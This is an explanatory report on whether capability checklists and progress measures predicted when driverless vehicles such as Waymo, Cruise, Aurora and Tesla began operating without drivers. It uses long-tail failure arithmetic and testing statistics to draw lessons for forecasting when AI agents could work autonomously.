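# Do capability checklists predict when an AI system will be fully autonomous? The record of driverless vehicles and what it implies for AI agents

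## What counts as full autonomy, and when it arrived on the road

A self-driving vehicle is a car or truck in which software steers, brakes and makes decisions in place of a human driver. Google started a project to build one in 2009, which became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Many other firms have since entered the field. For most of the decade after 2009, none of them ran a regular service without drivers, so engineers, investors and regulators judged progress by indirect measures. Some kept a capability checklist, which listed separate skills and marked each as present or absent. Others gave a single percentage for how much of the work was finished, or counted how often the person in a test car took over from the software.

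When a car can already keep its lane, stop at traffic lights and park, people often infer from measures like these that a car with no driver must be close. Driving is one of the few fields where anyone can now check that inference, because companies published their measures for years and vehicles with nobody at the wheel then arrived on known dates. Developers also publish skill scores, test results and counts of human interventions for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Readers try to work out from these when an agent could be left to work alone. The driving record can help them only if we first settle what the measures were supposed to predict.

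### Levels, conditions and people

Engineers usually describe driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system helps with both while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 3 system drives in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to be ready to take over. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes Level 4 systems as entirely responsible for the driving within specified conditions, such as location and weather, and Level 4 as the highest level anyone has deployed. A Level 5 system would be responsible for the driving in all conditions.

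The levels classify a system by what it is designed to do, so they are a poor guide to how far along it is. A company may test a Level 4 system for years with a safety driver, a person in the vehicle who takes over when needed. The system's level does not change when the company removes the safety driver.

The places, speeds, hours and weather in which a system is meant to drive itself are called its operational design domain. According to *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a report from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires permit applicants to state their domain and to certify for themselves that the vehicle can drive safely within it. A domain can be very small. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors,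 to carry passengers in 30 driverless cars on selected streets of San Francisco. The cars could go no faster than 30 miles per hour, could run only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and had to stay off the road in heavy rain, fog or smoke.

People may still be involved when the driver's seat is empty. A person elsewhere can provide remote assistance by sending the vehicle advice or instructions, for example on how to get around a blocked lane, while the software keeps driving. Remote driving means that the distant person works the controls. When Waymo opened its service in Phoenix, it stated in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) that no human driver was controlling the car, either in the vehicle or remotely. Outsiders have trouble verifying such statements. Federal crash reports include a category for remote personnel, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it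 does not separate remote driving from remote assistance.

A workable target for forecasts is driverless operation, meaning driving on public roads with no human in the vehicle able to take over. This definition allows remote assistance and any operational design domain, however narrow. It does not cover safety or profitability.

### Why the definition comes before the score

Whether a forecast of full autonomy was early, late or right depends on what counts as full autonomy, as Waymo's history shows. According to Waymo (2020), the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads took place in October 2015, when a blind man named Steve Mahan rode through Austin in a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. In the summer of 2019, the company began carrying a few hundred invited customers around suburban Phoenix without safety drivers, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo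 begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). It opened the driverless service to the public on October 8, 2020. A 2014 forecast that full autonomy would arrive in 2019 was therefore four years too late if the Austin ride counts, correct if the invited rides count, and a year too early if the public opening counts. If full autonomy means driving on any road in any weather, it has still not arrived.

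Geography matters as much as access. The prediction "driverless trucks by 2025" was right if one freight lane is enough, but it would have badly misled an Ohio haulage firm that had planned around it. The trucking company Aurora reported in its *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that it had begun regular driverless operation between Dallas and Houston on April 27, 2025. At that point it had validated its system for that lane only, in daytime and clear weather, and was scheduling two driverless trucks a day. It planned to add night driving and rain later that year.

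Access to a driverless service can be divided into three stages. In employee-only operation, the company carries its own staff. In invited operation, it chooses outsiders, often from a waiting list and sometimes on terms that limit what they may say. Waymo's first driverless riders in Phoenix had signed non-disclosure agreements, and their trips made up only 5 to 10 percent of the company's rides in 2020. In public service, anyone can ride, though they may have to sign up first. Cruise's *We're going commercial* (2022) added fares, defining a commercial service as "driverless, public, and fared". Fares are a less useful condition for testing a predictor of technical progress, because in California a company needs a regulator's permission to charge them.

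### The dates

| Service | First driverless rides or loads | Public service | Limits and later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix | Summer 2019, invited riders | October 8, 2020 | About 50 square miles at opening |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Autumn 2021, chief executive | February 2022; fares from June 2022 | 30 cars, at night; California suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023 |
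| Waymo, San Francisco | March 2022, employees; late 2022, residents | June 2024, open to anyone | Paid rides from August 2023 for people let in from a waiting list |
| Waymo, Los Angeles | 2023 | November 12, 2024, open to anyone | Invited riders from a waiting list from March 2024; about 80 square miles at opening |
| Aurora, Dallas to Houston | April 27, 2025, commercial freight | Does not apply | Daytime and clear weather |
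| Tesla, Austin | January 22, 2026, "a few" cars | September 2026, open to anyone | Chase cars followed the first rides |

These are all American services. Chinese companies, Baidu among them, also run driverless taxis in their own country.

Sources can disagree about when a service began even in a single city, mostly because they count from different stages. Teoh and colleagues put the start of Waymo's Los Angeles service in 2023, when the company logged 140,000 miles there without a driver. Liedtke (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, counted from the day Waymo began admitting riders from the waiting list, eight months before it opened the service to everyone. San Francisco has even more possible start dates. *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (Waymo, 2022) describes a Waymo engineer riding to work in March 2022 with nobody at the wheel. Residents began riding in late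 2022, and the company later received permission to charge them, which Waymo (2023) called "the true beginning of our commercial operations". The waiting list ended in June 2024, when the company opened the app to everyone (Waymo, 2024).

Cruise is the only company in the table that reached the outcome and then lost it. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and deployment but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites a finding that the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation and a rule against misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then halted driverless operation everywhere, including in Austin, Houston and Phoenix.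 General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the company, stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024, citing long development times, high costs and growing competition, according to *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024). An investor who relied on a correct forecast that Cruise would reach driverless operation early would still have lost money.

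Tesla's start date is the hardest to pin down. It launched its Austin service in June 2025 with human supervisors in the front seats. In January 2026 it took them out of a few cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The Drive (2026) then pointed to a rider's video that showed safety monitors following the taxi in separate vehicles. Those rides count as driverless operation, since no monitor in the taxi could take over, but Tesla was still paying people to watch from close by. In August, Bonk (2026) judged in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* that the Austin fleet as a whole seemed to be running on its own. In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and one of its vice presidents announced that anyone could ride, as quoted in Slashdot's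 *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin* (2026). January is the right date for a forecast about the first driverless ride, but August or September is more defensible for a forecast about a service that had stopped depending on monitors.

### The position in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead in the United States. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted 15 metropolitan areas served by Waymo in October 2026. Such counts depend on where one draws a city's boundary. At the start of September, after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a fleet of 4,000 vehicles and a plan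 for 20,000 by the end of 2027. The cars are spread very unevenly. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger relayed in September, put more than 1,200 in San Francisco and a few dozen in Denver.

Most of this growth came well after the dates in the table. Waymo drove about 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to company figures cited by Teoh and colleagues. In August 2023 it was giving just over 10,000 driverless rides a week in Phoenix and San Francisco together. By September 2026 it was giving roughly 357,000 a week in California alone, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). So a forecast about jobs or city traffic needs a target later than the first driverless ride, possibly by several years.

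Tesla is a distant second by mileage. It reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July 2026 and more than a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo as of August. Kothari cautioned that Tesla had not made clear whether its total included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The same article put Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, based on a tracker that relies on public and crowd-sourced data.

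### Three tests of a predictor

A measure of progress may be good for one purpose and useless for another, so it helps to ask three questions about each measure.

The first is whether the measure ranks companies correctly, meaning that companies with better scores reach driverless operation sooner. Companies that never reach it belong at the bottom of the ranking, and the measure fails if they score as well as Waymo.

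The second question is whether the measure gives the right date for one company. A manager who reads "90 percent done" wants to know when the remaining 10 percent will be finished, and cannot learn that from a correct ranking of competitors.

The third concerns lead time, the time between a company reaching a given value on a measure and starting driverless operation. If lead times were stable across companies, forecasters could use one company's to predict when another will start. Suppose two companies reach the value in the same order in which they later start driverless operation, but one takes two years and the other takes eight. The measure ranks them perfectly but is nearly useless for predicting when a third company will start.

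This last test is demanding even for an unusually favorable signal. Suppose we use a company's first driverless rides for outsiders to predict when it will open the service to the public. By the time of those rides, the technology is working and the company has already accepted the risk. Waymo still took about 15 months to go from those rides to a public opening in Phoenix, about a year and a half in San Francisco and eight months in Los Angeles. Regulation explains part of the San Francisco delay, and growing experience may explain the shorter wait in Los Angeles. Still, the longest interval is more than twice the shortest. Checklists and percentages come years earlier, so their lead times have more room to vary.

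Few companies have reached full autonomy, which limits what any of the tests can establish. In June 2025, by SFCTA's count, 30 companies had permission to test in California with a safety driver, 6 to test without one and 3 to deploy commercially, and a deployment permit does not always mean an empty driver's seat. The four companies in the table above can be ordered in 24 ways, so a measure with no connection to progress would still rank them perfectly about 4 percent of the time. Someone who tried five such measures, each unrelated to the others, would have nearly a one-in-five chance of finding a perfect record. Counting each of Waymo's cities as a separate case does not help much, since they share software, managers and a budget. A clear failure is more informative than a success, because a single company that passed a mark years before removing its drivers, or that never removed them,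 shows that the mark does not guarantee the early arrival of full autonomy.

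## Why a nearly complete checklist can be far from a working system

A company can truthfully check off every capability on a list and still be years from removing its safety drivers, because each trip calls on many skills and their small failure rates add up. Rare situations are also so numerous that together they can cause most of the remaining failures, a pattern engineers call the long tail.

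### Small failure rates add up

Suppose a trip across town requires 40 skills, such as merging, reading a traffic light and yielding to a pedestrian, and the car handles each of them 99.9 percent of the time. The chance that the whole trip goes well is 0.999 to the 40th power, or 0.961, so about one trip in 25 fails. If each skill worked 99 percent of the time, one trip in three would fail. At 99.99 percent, it would be one in 250. Most companies would tick all 40 boxes in all three cases, so the checklist would not show how often trips fail.

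When failure rates are small, adding them gives a close estimate of the overall failure rate. If a trip uses 40 skills and each fails 0.1 percent of the time, about 4 percent of trips will fail. For a company that can tolerate only one failed trip in 10,000, each skill can fail no more than once in 400,000 uses. The same shortcut works for any chain of steps, including the minutes of work in the half-life model of AI agent failure.

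Multiplying the success rates assumes the skills fail independently, so a car that has just misread a light is no more likely than usual to botch the next merge. Real failures often share a cause. Suppose one trip in 100 takes place in heavy rain, each skill then fails 10 percent of the time, and nothing ever fails in dry weather. Each skill still averages 99.9 percent, but the failures fall on the same rainy trips, so only about one trip in 100 fails. The share of failed trips can range from 0.1 percent, if all the skills fail on the same trips, to 4 percent, if no trip has more than one failure. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case. A shared cause is also easier to avoid, since the company can exclude rain from its operational design domain when it launches.

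Those limits hold only if 99.9 percent is the success rate on real trips. A car may handle several things badly in combination even if it handles each one well separately. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman describes a person holding the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it around. Any respectable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, so a developer would tick all three boxes. Forty skills form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, far more than anyone would put on a checklist.

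However, the arithmetic overstates the risk for a car that can recover from its mistakes. If the car detects nine in ten of them and stops safely or requests remote assistance, one trip in 250 ends badly instead of one in 25. Koopman thinks robotaxis depend on this kind of help, but warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, when they most need it.

### Why the next nine can cost more than the last

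Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine", as in going from 99 to 99.9 percent success. The amount of driving needed to gain a nine depends on how the remaining failures are spread across different kinds of situations.

Let a hazard type be any kind of situation that the software mishandles, and let L be how often it occurs per mile. Suppose that the number of hazard types with rates near L is proportional to L^(−1−a), where a is between 0 and 1. A larger a means that more of the danger comes from very rare types. With a = 0.5, the tenth most common hazard type occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each type the first time the fleet encounters it.

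After t miles, the fleet has still not met a hazard of rate L with probability e^(−Lt). Each hazard that it has not met still causes L failures per mile. Adding these up over all types gives the remaining failure rate, where c is a constant:

R(t) = c ∫ L · L^(−1−a) · e^(−Lt) dL = c ∫ L^(−a) · e^(−Lt) dL

Substituting u = Lt takes t outside the integral:

R(t) = c · t^(−(1−a)) · ∫ u^(−a) · e^(−u) du

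Once the fleet has met the most common hazards many times, the last integral is nearly constant. The failure rate therefore falls as t^(−(1−a)), and each additional nine, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, requires 10^(1/(1−a)) times as many miles. If a = 0.5, that is 100 times as many. A fleet that fails once per 1,000 miles after a million miles of testing would fail once per 10,000 miles after 100 million, and once per 100,000 after 10 billion. Ten billion miles is about 50 times the total Waymo had reported by August 2026. The multiplier is very sensitive to a, rising from about 18 at a = 0.2 to 100,000 at a = 0.8.

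If all hazards are equally common, the failure rate instead falls exponentially. With m types of hazard that each occur r times per mile, the remaining failure rate after t miles is m · r · e^(−rt), so each additional nine takes the same 2.3/r miles. For example, with 100 hazards that each occur once per million miles, the fleet starts with one failure per 10,000 miles and gains another nine every 2.3 million miles. Both results have counterparts in machine learning. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) considers a learner that gets an item right only if it has seen that item before. As the number of examples grows, the learner's error falls exponentially if all items are equally common, and as a power law if a few are common and many are rare.

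However, if a fleet's total mileage grows exponentially, each hundredfold increase takes the same amount of time. When a = 0.5, a fleet that doubles its total every year needs 6.6 years for each nine, and one that increases it tenfold every year needs two. Waymo's annual driverless mileage in Phoenix roughly quadrupled each year between 2020 and 2024. If total mileage grew at that pace, each nine would take a little over three years. Growth like this is hard to sustain before launch, because every extra test car needs a paid safety driver.

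Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a simpler rule in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He described a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is a constant amount of work", and guessed that Tesla had achieved two or three nines in about five years, which is roughly two years each. If work means miles, the rule fits hazards of equal rate and contradicts the long-tail model. If work means engineering effort or calendar time, the rule is compatible with a long tail as long as mileage keeps growing exponentially. Karpathy gave no measurements, so his remark does not show which model is right.

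A good demonstration is weak evidence that a system is close to working. A car that fails on one ride in ten still gives nine visitors out of ten a perfect ride. Karpathy recalled having a perfect ride in one of Waymo's early cars in about 2014 and thinking that the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public six years later. That experience also contributed to Karpathy's forecast that AI agents would take about a decade, which Willison reported in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025).

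The long-tail model is only illustrative, and its assumption that every fix works is optimistic. If each attempted fix had a 50 percent chance of working, the fleet would need twice as many miles to reach any given failure rate, but the next nine would still require a hundredfold increase in miles. Hazards that engineers can never fix would limit progress more. If they caused 1 percent of the original failures, no amount of driving would gain more than two nines. Koopman takes this possibility seriously, citing a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. New hazards that appear as roads and habits change would have a similar effect.

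The model may also be too pessimistic, because it treats every hazard as a separate lesson. A car that learns to obey one police officer's hand signals may well understand the next officer's too. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data generated by a hidden hierarchy of shared rules. In the basic version of the paper's model, learning follows an S-shaped curve: error stays high until the learner has enough examples to infer the rules, then drops quickly. If driving is like this, progress could look poor for years and then speed up. By contrast, Mobileye, which develops driving systems, conjectures in *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* that deep networks scale even worse with rare scenarios than its own simplified analysis suggests. Neither argument includes a measured value of a for a real fleet.

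### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Two fleets with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how much they improve when engineers fix the failures found in testing. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagined two fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 types of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, and the second faces 100,000 types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, both have met about 1,000 surprises. The first fleet has met every type about ten times, and with luck its engineers have fixed them all. The second has met only about 1 percent of its types, and fixing those improves its record from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

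Within each of these fleets all surprises are equally common, so each nine takes a fixed number of miles, 230 million for the fleet with 100 types and 230 billion for the other. A long tail mixes many such groups, and a fleet first works through the ones that take the fewest miles. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a "drive/fail/fix" process might never reach acceptable safety, and that cars would need some way to detect that they had met a surprise.

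A company can tell which kind of fleet it has by checking whether the fleet's failures repeat. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a type nobody has seen. It is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

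Suppose a test fleet logs 100 failures in a million miles, and engineers sort them into 40 types. Fifteen types appeared three or more times and account for 70 failures, five types appeared twice, and 20 appeared once. To see how often a failure is of a new type, we can remove each failure from the log in turn and check whether the other 99 include one of the same type. They don't for the 20 failures whose type appeared only once, so we estimate that about 20 percent of future failures will be of a type that is not on the list.

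Now suppose the engineers fix all 40 types perfectly, completing their checklist. The fleet used to fail every 10,000 miles and will now fail about every 50,000, an improvement of less than one nine. In Koopman's examples, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises in the fleet with 100,000 types would be one of a kind, giving an estimate of 99 percent. In the fleet with 100 types, almost none would be one of a kind.

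The same log gives a rough value for a. If the hazards follow a power law, the fraction of observed types seen only once approaches a as the log grows, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014). Here that fraction is 20/40, or 0.5, so the next nine would require a hundred times as many miles. A hundred failures are too few for a precise estimate, and an error of 0.1 in a would change the multiplier from 100 to about 46 or about 316.

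Both estimates assume that failures are independent and that the chance of each kind stays the same. Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge that independence can be unrealistic, since a word in a sentence depends on the words before it. Likewise, a fleet that passes the same badly marked construction site every day will log the same failure many times, which makes the list of known failures look more complete than it is. The hazards also change when the fleet moves to another city.

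The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the failures. They could treat "cyclist" as one type or split it into types such as "cyclist at dusk", "cyclist carrying a ladder" and "cyclist riding against traffic", each with fewer examples. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They split 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, which produced 78 distinct states. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the probability fell in states with fewer than five examples. Part of that result comes from cutting a small dataset into many pieces, but anyone who writes a checklist also has to choose how finely to divide it, and broad items quickly gather enough examples while hiding the cases that matter.

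Pal and colleagues also split a system's overall accuracy into the parts that come from well-covered and poorly covered situations. Suppose 95 percent of situations are well covered, and the car mishandles one in 10,000 of those and one in 100 of the rest. The poorly covered situations then cause 84 percent of all failures, so perfecting the car's handling of the well-covered ones would remove only 16 percent.

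### Proof by driving

A company might skip the checklist and try to show that its failure rate is low by driving enough miles without a failure. By the rule of three, if a car drives n miles without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. If the true failure rate is F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1−F)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for n gives the distance needed, ln(0.05)/ln(1−F), which is very close to 3/F when F is small.

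*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate, 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

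Showing that the cars are better than people takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, a test at 95 percent confidence would need 5 billion miles to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance. More frequent events are far easier to measure. A fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for reported crashes.

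*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all calculated their billions of miles with a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for RAND's 5 billion miles, because a fleet would average about 43 deaths over that distance. It is more serious for Mobileye's estimate that showing a 99.9 percent improvement would take 30 billion miles, because a fleet that safe would average a third of one death over that distance.

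The assumption of a constant failure rate is a bigger weakness. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that companies change their software and move into new areas while they collect miles. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its software every month would have to drive 275 million miles within a month to prove any one version safe.

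Zhao and colleagues also show how other evidence can shorten the road test. Their method starts from a limited prior belief and works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. If simulations and design checks have already made an assessor 90 percent confident that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers, about 69 million miles without a death would make the assessor 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as they are. With a prior confidence of only 50 percent, the requirement is 273 million miles, practically the same as RAND's. How much road testing this avoids therefore depends on the strength of the earlier evidence. Their 95 percent is also the probability that the car is safe enough, whereas RAND's means that a car that wasn't safe enough would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record.

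Simulation can also reduce the number of test miles needed. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that almost all the cases covered by random testing can be safe and uninformative. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, concentrated their simulations on dangerous cases and then corrected for that selection. On a highway scenario, this was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. But their estimate of the probability of an accident relies on an assumed model of traffic behavior, so it leaves out any hazard missing from that model. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) similarly argue that engineers who keep fixing bugs until a simulation passes have removed only the bugs their tests can find.

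### What each measure should be able to predict

A percent-complete figure is meaningless until we know what it is a percentage of. Suppose driverless operation requires a car to handle 99.9999 percent of situations, and it now handles 99.9 percent. An executive could truthfully call the car 99.9 percent of the way there, but counted in nines it is halfway, with three of the six it needs. If a = 0.5 and the fleet drives the same distance every year, it has covered a millionth of the miles it will need. In theory, such figures will therefore give dates that are much too early, especially when extrapolated in a straight line.

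Counts of human takeovers should do better at ranking companies because they measure failure directly. The comparison is fair only if the companies drive in similar places and count the same events. The counts are still a poor guide to launch dates. Koopman's two fleets had the same rate, even though one was nearly finished and the other had hardly started. A forecaster would also need to know how fast the rate is falling and what share of the failures are new. A record of driverless miles is the most direct evidence, but it comes too late to predict a company's first launch, though it could help predict its launch in the next city.

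Lead times should vary a great deal for any of these measures. Two companies could complete the same checklist on the same day and each still need two more nines, which takes 10,000 times as many miles when a = 0.5. If one multiplies its total mileage by ten every year, it will be ready in four years, while the other will need about 13 if it doubles its total every year.

A checklist should be more useful for ruling companies out than for predicting when they will succeed. A car that can't turn left across traffic is not ready for a city where it has to. The ticks become informative when hazards are few and common, conditions stay fixed, and each tick stands for a measured success rate on whole trips. It also helps if the car can stop safely when it meets something new. A single freight lane in daytime and clear weather, like Aurora's first, comes closer to meeting these requirements than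 a whole city does. Mcity (2019), a vehicle-testing center at the University of Michigan, proposed a safety test that checks competence in the majority of driving scenarios separately from unusual "corner cases". A company could use its own failure log to find out whether the list is enough. If only 10 of its last 1,000 failures were of a type that appeared only once in the log, fixing every type on the list should remove about 99 percent of failures.

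## Feature checklists and the years that followed them

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held an early driving test for cars with nobody inside on November 3, 2007. In this test, the Urban Challenge, cars at a former air base in Victorville, California, had to merge, pass, park and cross intersections among other vehicles, some with human drivers. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists the criteria, beginning with basic navigation and basic traffic and continuing to advanced categories. Under basic navigation, a car had to stay in its lane, obey speed limits, stop at stop lines and make U-turns. Under basic traffic, it had to take its turn at intersections, keep its distance and wait in a queue.

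Teams reported their progress in the same terms. In its April 2007 *Technical Report — DARPA Urban Challenge*, Team MIT claimed to have all of the basic navigation behaviors and some of the basic traffic behaviors. Carnegie Mellon's team, the eventual winner, claimed a majority of the basic skills in its technical paper, *Tartan Racing*, and predicted that "more advanced capabilities will quickly develop". They did, and in November six of the 11 finalists completed the course. The checklist was a good guide to performance in the race because it listed the skills being tested.

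The race was a poor guide to public roads because it involved no traffic lights or pedestrians, and a car had to work for only one day. Waymo did not begin regular passenger rides without a safety driver until the summer of 2019, nearly 12 years later. A loss of expertise doesn't explain the gap. According to the 2010 account *Google robocar breakthrough*, Google's project brought together Sebastian Thrun, from the Stanford team that came second, and Chris Urmson, from the team that won.

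### Google's ten routes

In early 2009, Google's founders challenged their new team to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) dates the first completed route to December 2009 and the last to nine months later. The team also had a target of more than 100,000 miles on public roads, according to Google's research lab X.

Completing a route showed only that the car could drive it once. If the car needed help every 50 miles on average, its chance of covering 100 miles without help would be e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If the team could try again after each failure, it would need about seven attempts per route and 74 for all ten, which is at most 7,400 miles of driving. Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles by October 2010, so even a car that needed help that often could have completed the list.

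The real car was probably better. *Google robocar breakthrough* mentions stretches of up to 1,000 miles in which the human saw no need for a safety correction, though on a reporter's test ride the human took the wheel when a cyclist ran a red light. But by the rule of three, even 1,000 miles without a failure would only show that the car failed less often than about once every 330 miles. The longest such stretch in 140,000 miles is even weaker evidence, because someone picked it out afterwards.

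Google's leaders thought much work remained after the cars completed the list. Thrun expected deployment to be more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). He was right, as the invited rides in Phoenix began almost nine years later. Google co-founder Sergey Brin called a thousand miles "a good deal" but told reporters that the cars needed to get to a million, Fox News reported. If Brin meant a million miles without intervention, the cars needed another three nines of reliability. Thrun must have based his estimate on a judgment about the remaining work, since completing ten routes was equally compatible with a wait of two years or twenty.

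### From 28 competencies to 47

The best-known checklist began as advice to a regulator. California's DMV had to write rules for automated vehicles when no technical standards existed, and it turned to California PATH, a transportation research program at the University of California. Nowakowski and Shladover (2014) argued in *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* that proper performance tests would take far more work than the DMV's timetable allowed. In their view, the DMV could for the moment only name some minimum "behavioral competencies" and check that manufacturers had tested for them.

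In September 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, adapted PATH's research into a list of 28 competencies in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. The items vary greatly in scope. Detecting traffic signals and responding to them are separate items, while "Follow Local and State Driving Laws" is one item that covers the whole vehicle code.

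In October 2017, Waymo (2017) published a safety report that listed all 28 and added 19 more, for a total of 47. The additions included animals, motorcyclists, school buses, railroad crossings and faded lane markings. Waymo tested each item extensively. For left turns across oncoming traffic, it staged dozens of situations on a closed course, including some with a large truck blocking the car's view, and then created hundreds of variations of each in simulation. It still called this kind of testing "merely a starting point" for validation on public roads.

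Waymo's updated report, *On The Road to Fully Self-Driving* (September 2020), contains the same 47 items, so the checklist did not reflect the company's progress in the three years between the two reports. In that time, Waymo's total autonomous driving on public roads grew from 3.5 million miles to more than 20 million, and its simulated driving from 8 million miles a day to about 20 million. It also began regular passenger rides without safety drivers. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public the month after the updated report.

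### Tesla's "feature complete"

Software developers call a product feature complete when all its planned functions exist, even if they don't yet work reliably. In February 2019, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk promised "feature complete" self-driving by the end of the year. He said the car would find its owner in a parking lot, pick them up and drive all the way to the destination without an intervention.

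Journalists drew different conclusions from the same podcast interview. *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up* (Newcomb, 2019) took Musk to mean that a Tesla could drive with no human present. Electrek's *Tesla's Self-Driving system is coming by the end of the year* (2019) stressed that a driver would still have to oversee the car. The list of functions fits both readings, because a car that completes most trips unaided has every function on the list but still needs a driver.

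Musk expected full self-driving to come soon after the features were complete. InsideEVs' *Musk* (2019) reported a target of full self-driving by the end of 2020, a year after the features were due. Tesla missed the 2019 date for the features and began releasing its city-street software to selected customers in October 2020. It took the safety monitors out of a few cars in Austin more than five years after that release. Aurora later named a milestone for its trucks "Feature Complete."

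### How long the wait was

| Checklist | Date completed | Wait until regular driverless passenger rides | Wait until public driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's Urban Challenge tasks | November 2007 | Nearly 12 years (Waymo) | 13 years (Waymo) |
| Google's ten routes | About September 2010 | Nearly 9 years | 10 years |
| The 47 competencies | Waymo was testing for all of them by October 2017 | Under 2 years | 3 years |
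| Tesla's functions | October 2020 at the earliest, for selected customers | 5 years | Nearly 6 years |

The dates for Waymo's 47 competencies and Tesla's functions are the least certain. Waymo published what it tested for, but not when its cars passed. The wait also depends on what counts as the start of driverless operation. In November 2017, Waymo announced that it was already testing a few cars near Phoenix with an empty driver's seat and an employee in the back. If those tests count, the wait after the 47-item list falls to about a month. If Steve Mahan's single ride through Austin in 2015 counts, the wait after Google's routes falls to about five years.

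The waits until regular rides range from under two years to nearly 12, and the waits until public service from three years to 13. Both ranges are far too wide for forecasting. The waits for DARPA's tasks, Google's routes and the 47 competencies all end with the same Waymo launch in Phoenix, so lists completed later were bound to have shorter waits, and this is not evidence that longer checklists give closer predictions. Google's routes and Tesla's functions make a fairer comparison, since both amounted to driving whole trips without help and the two companies launched separately, but one wait was still nearly twice as long as the other.

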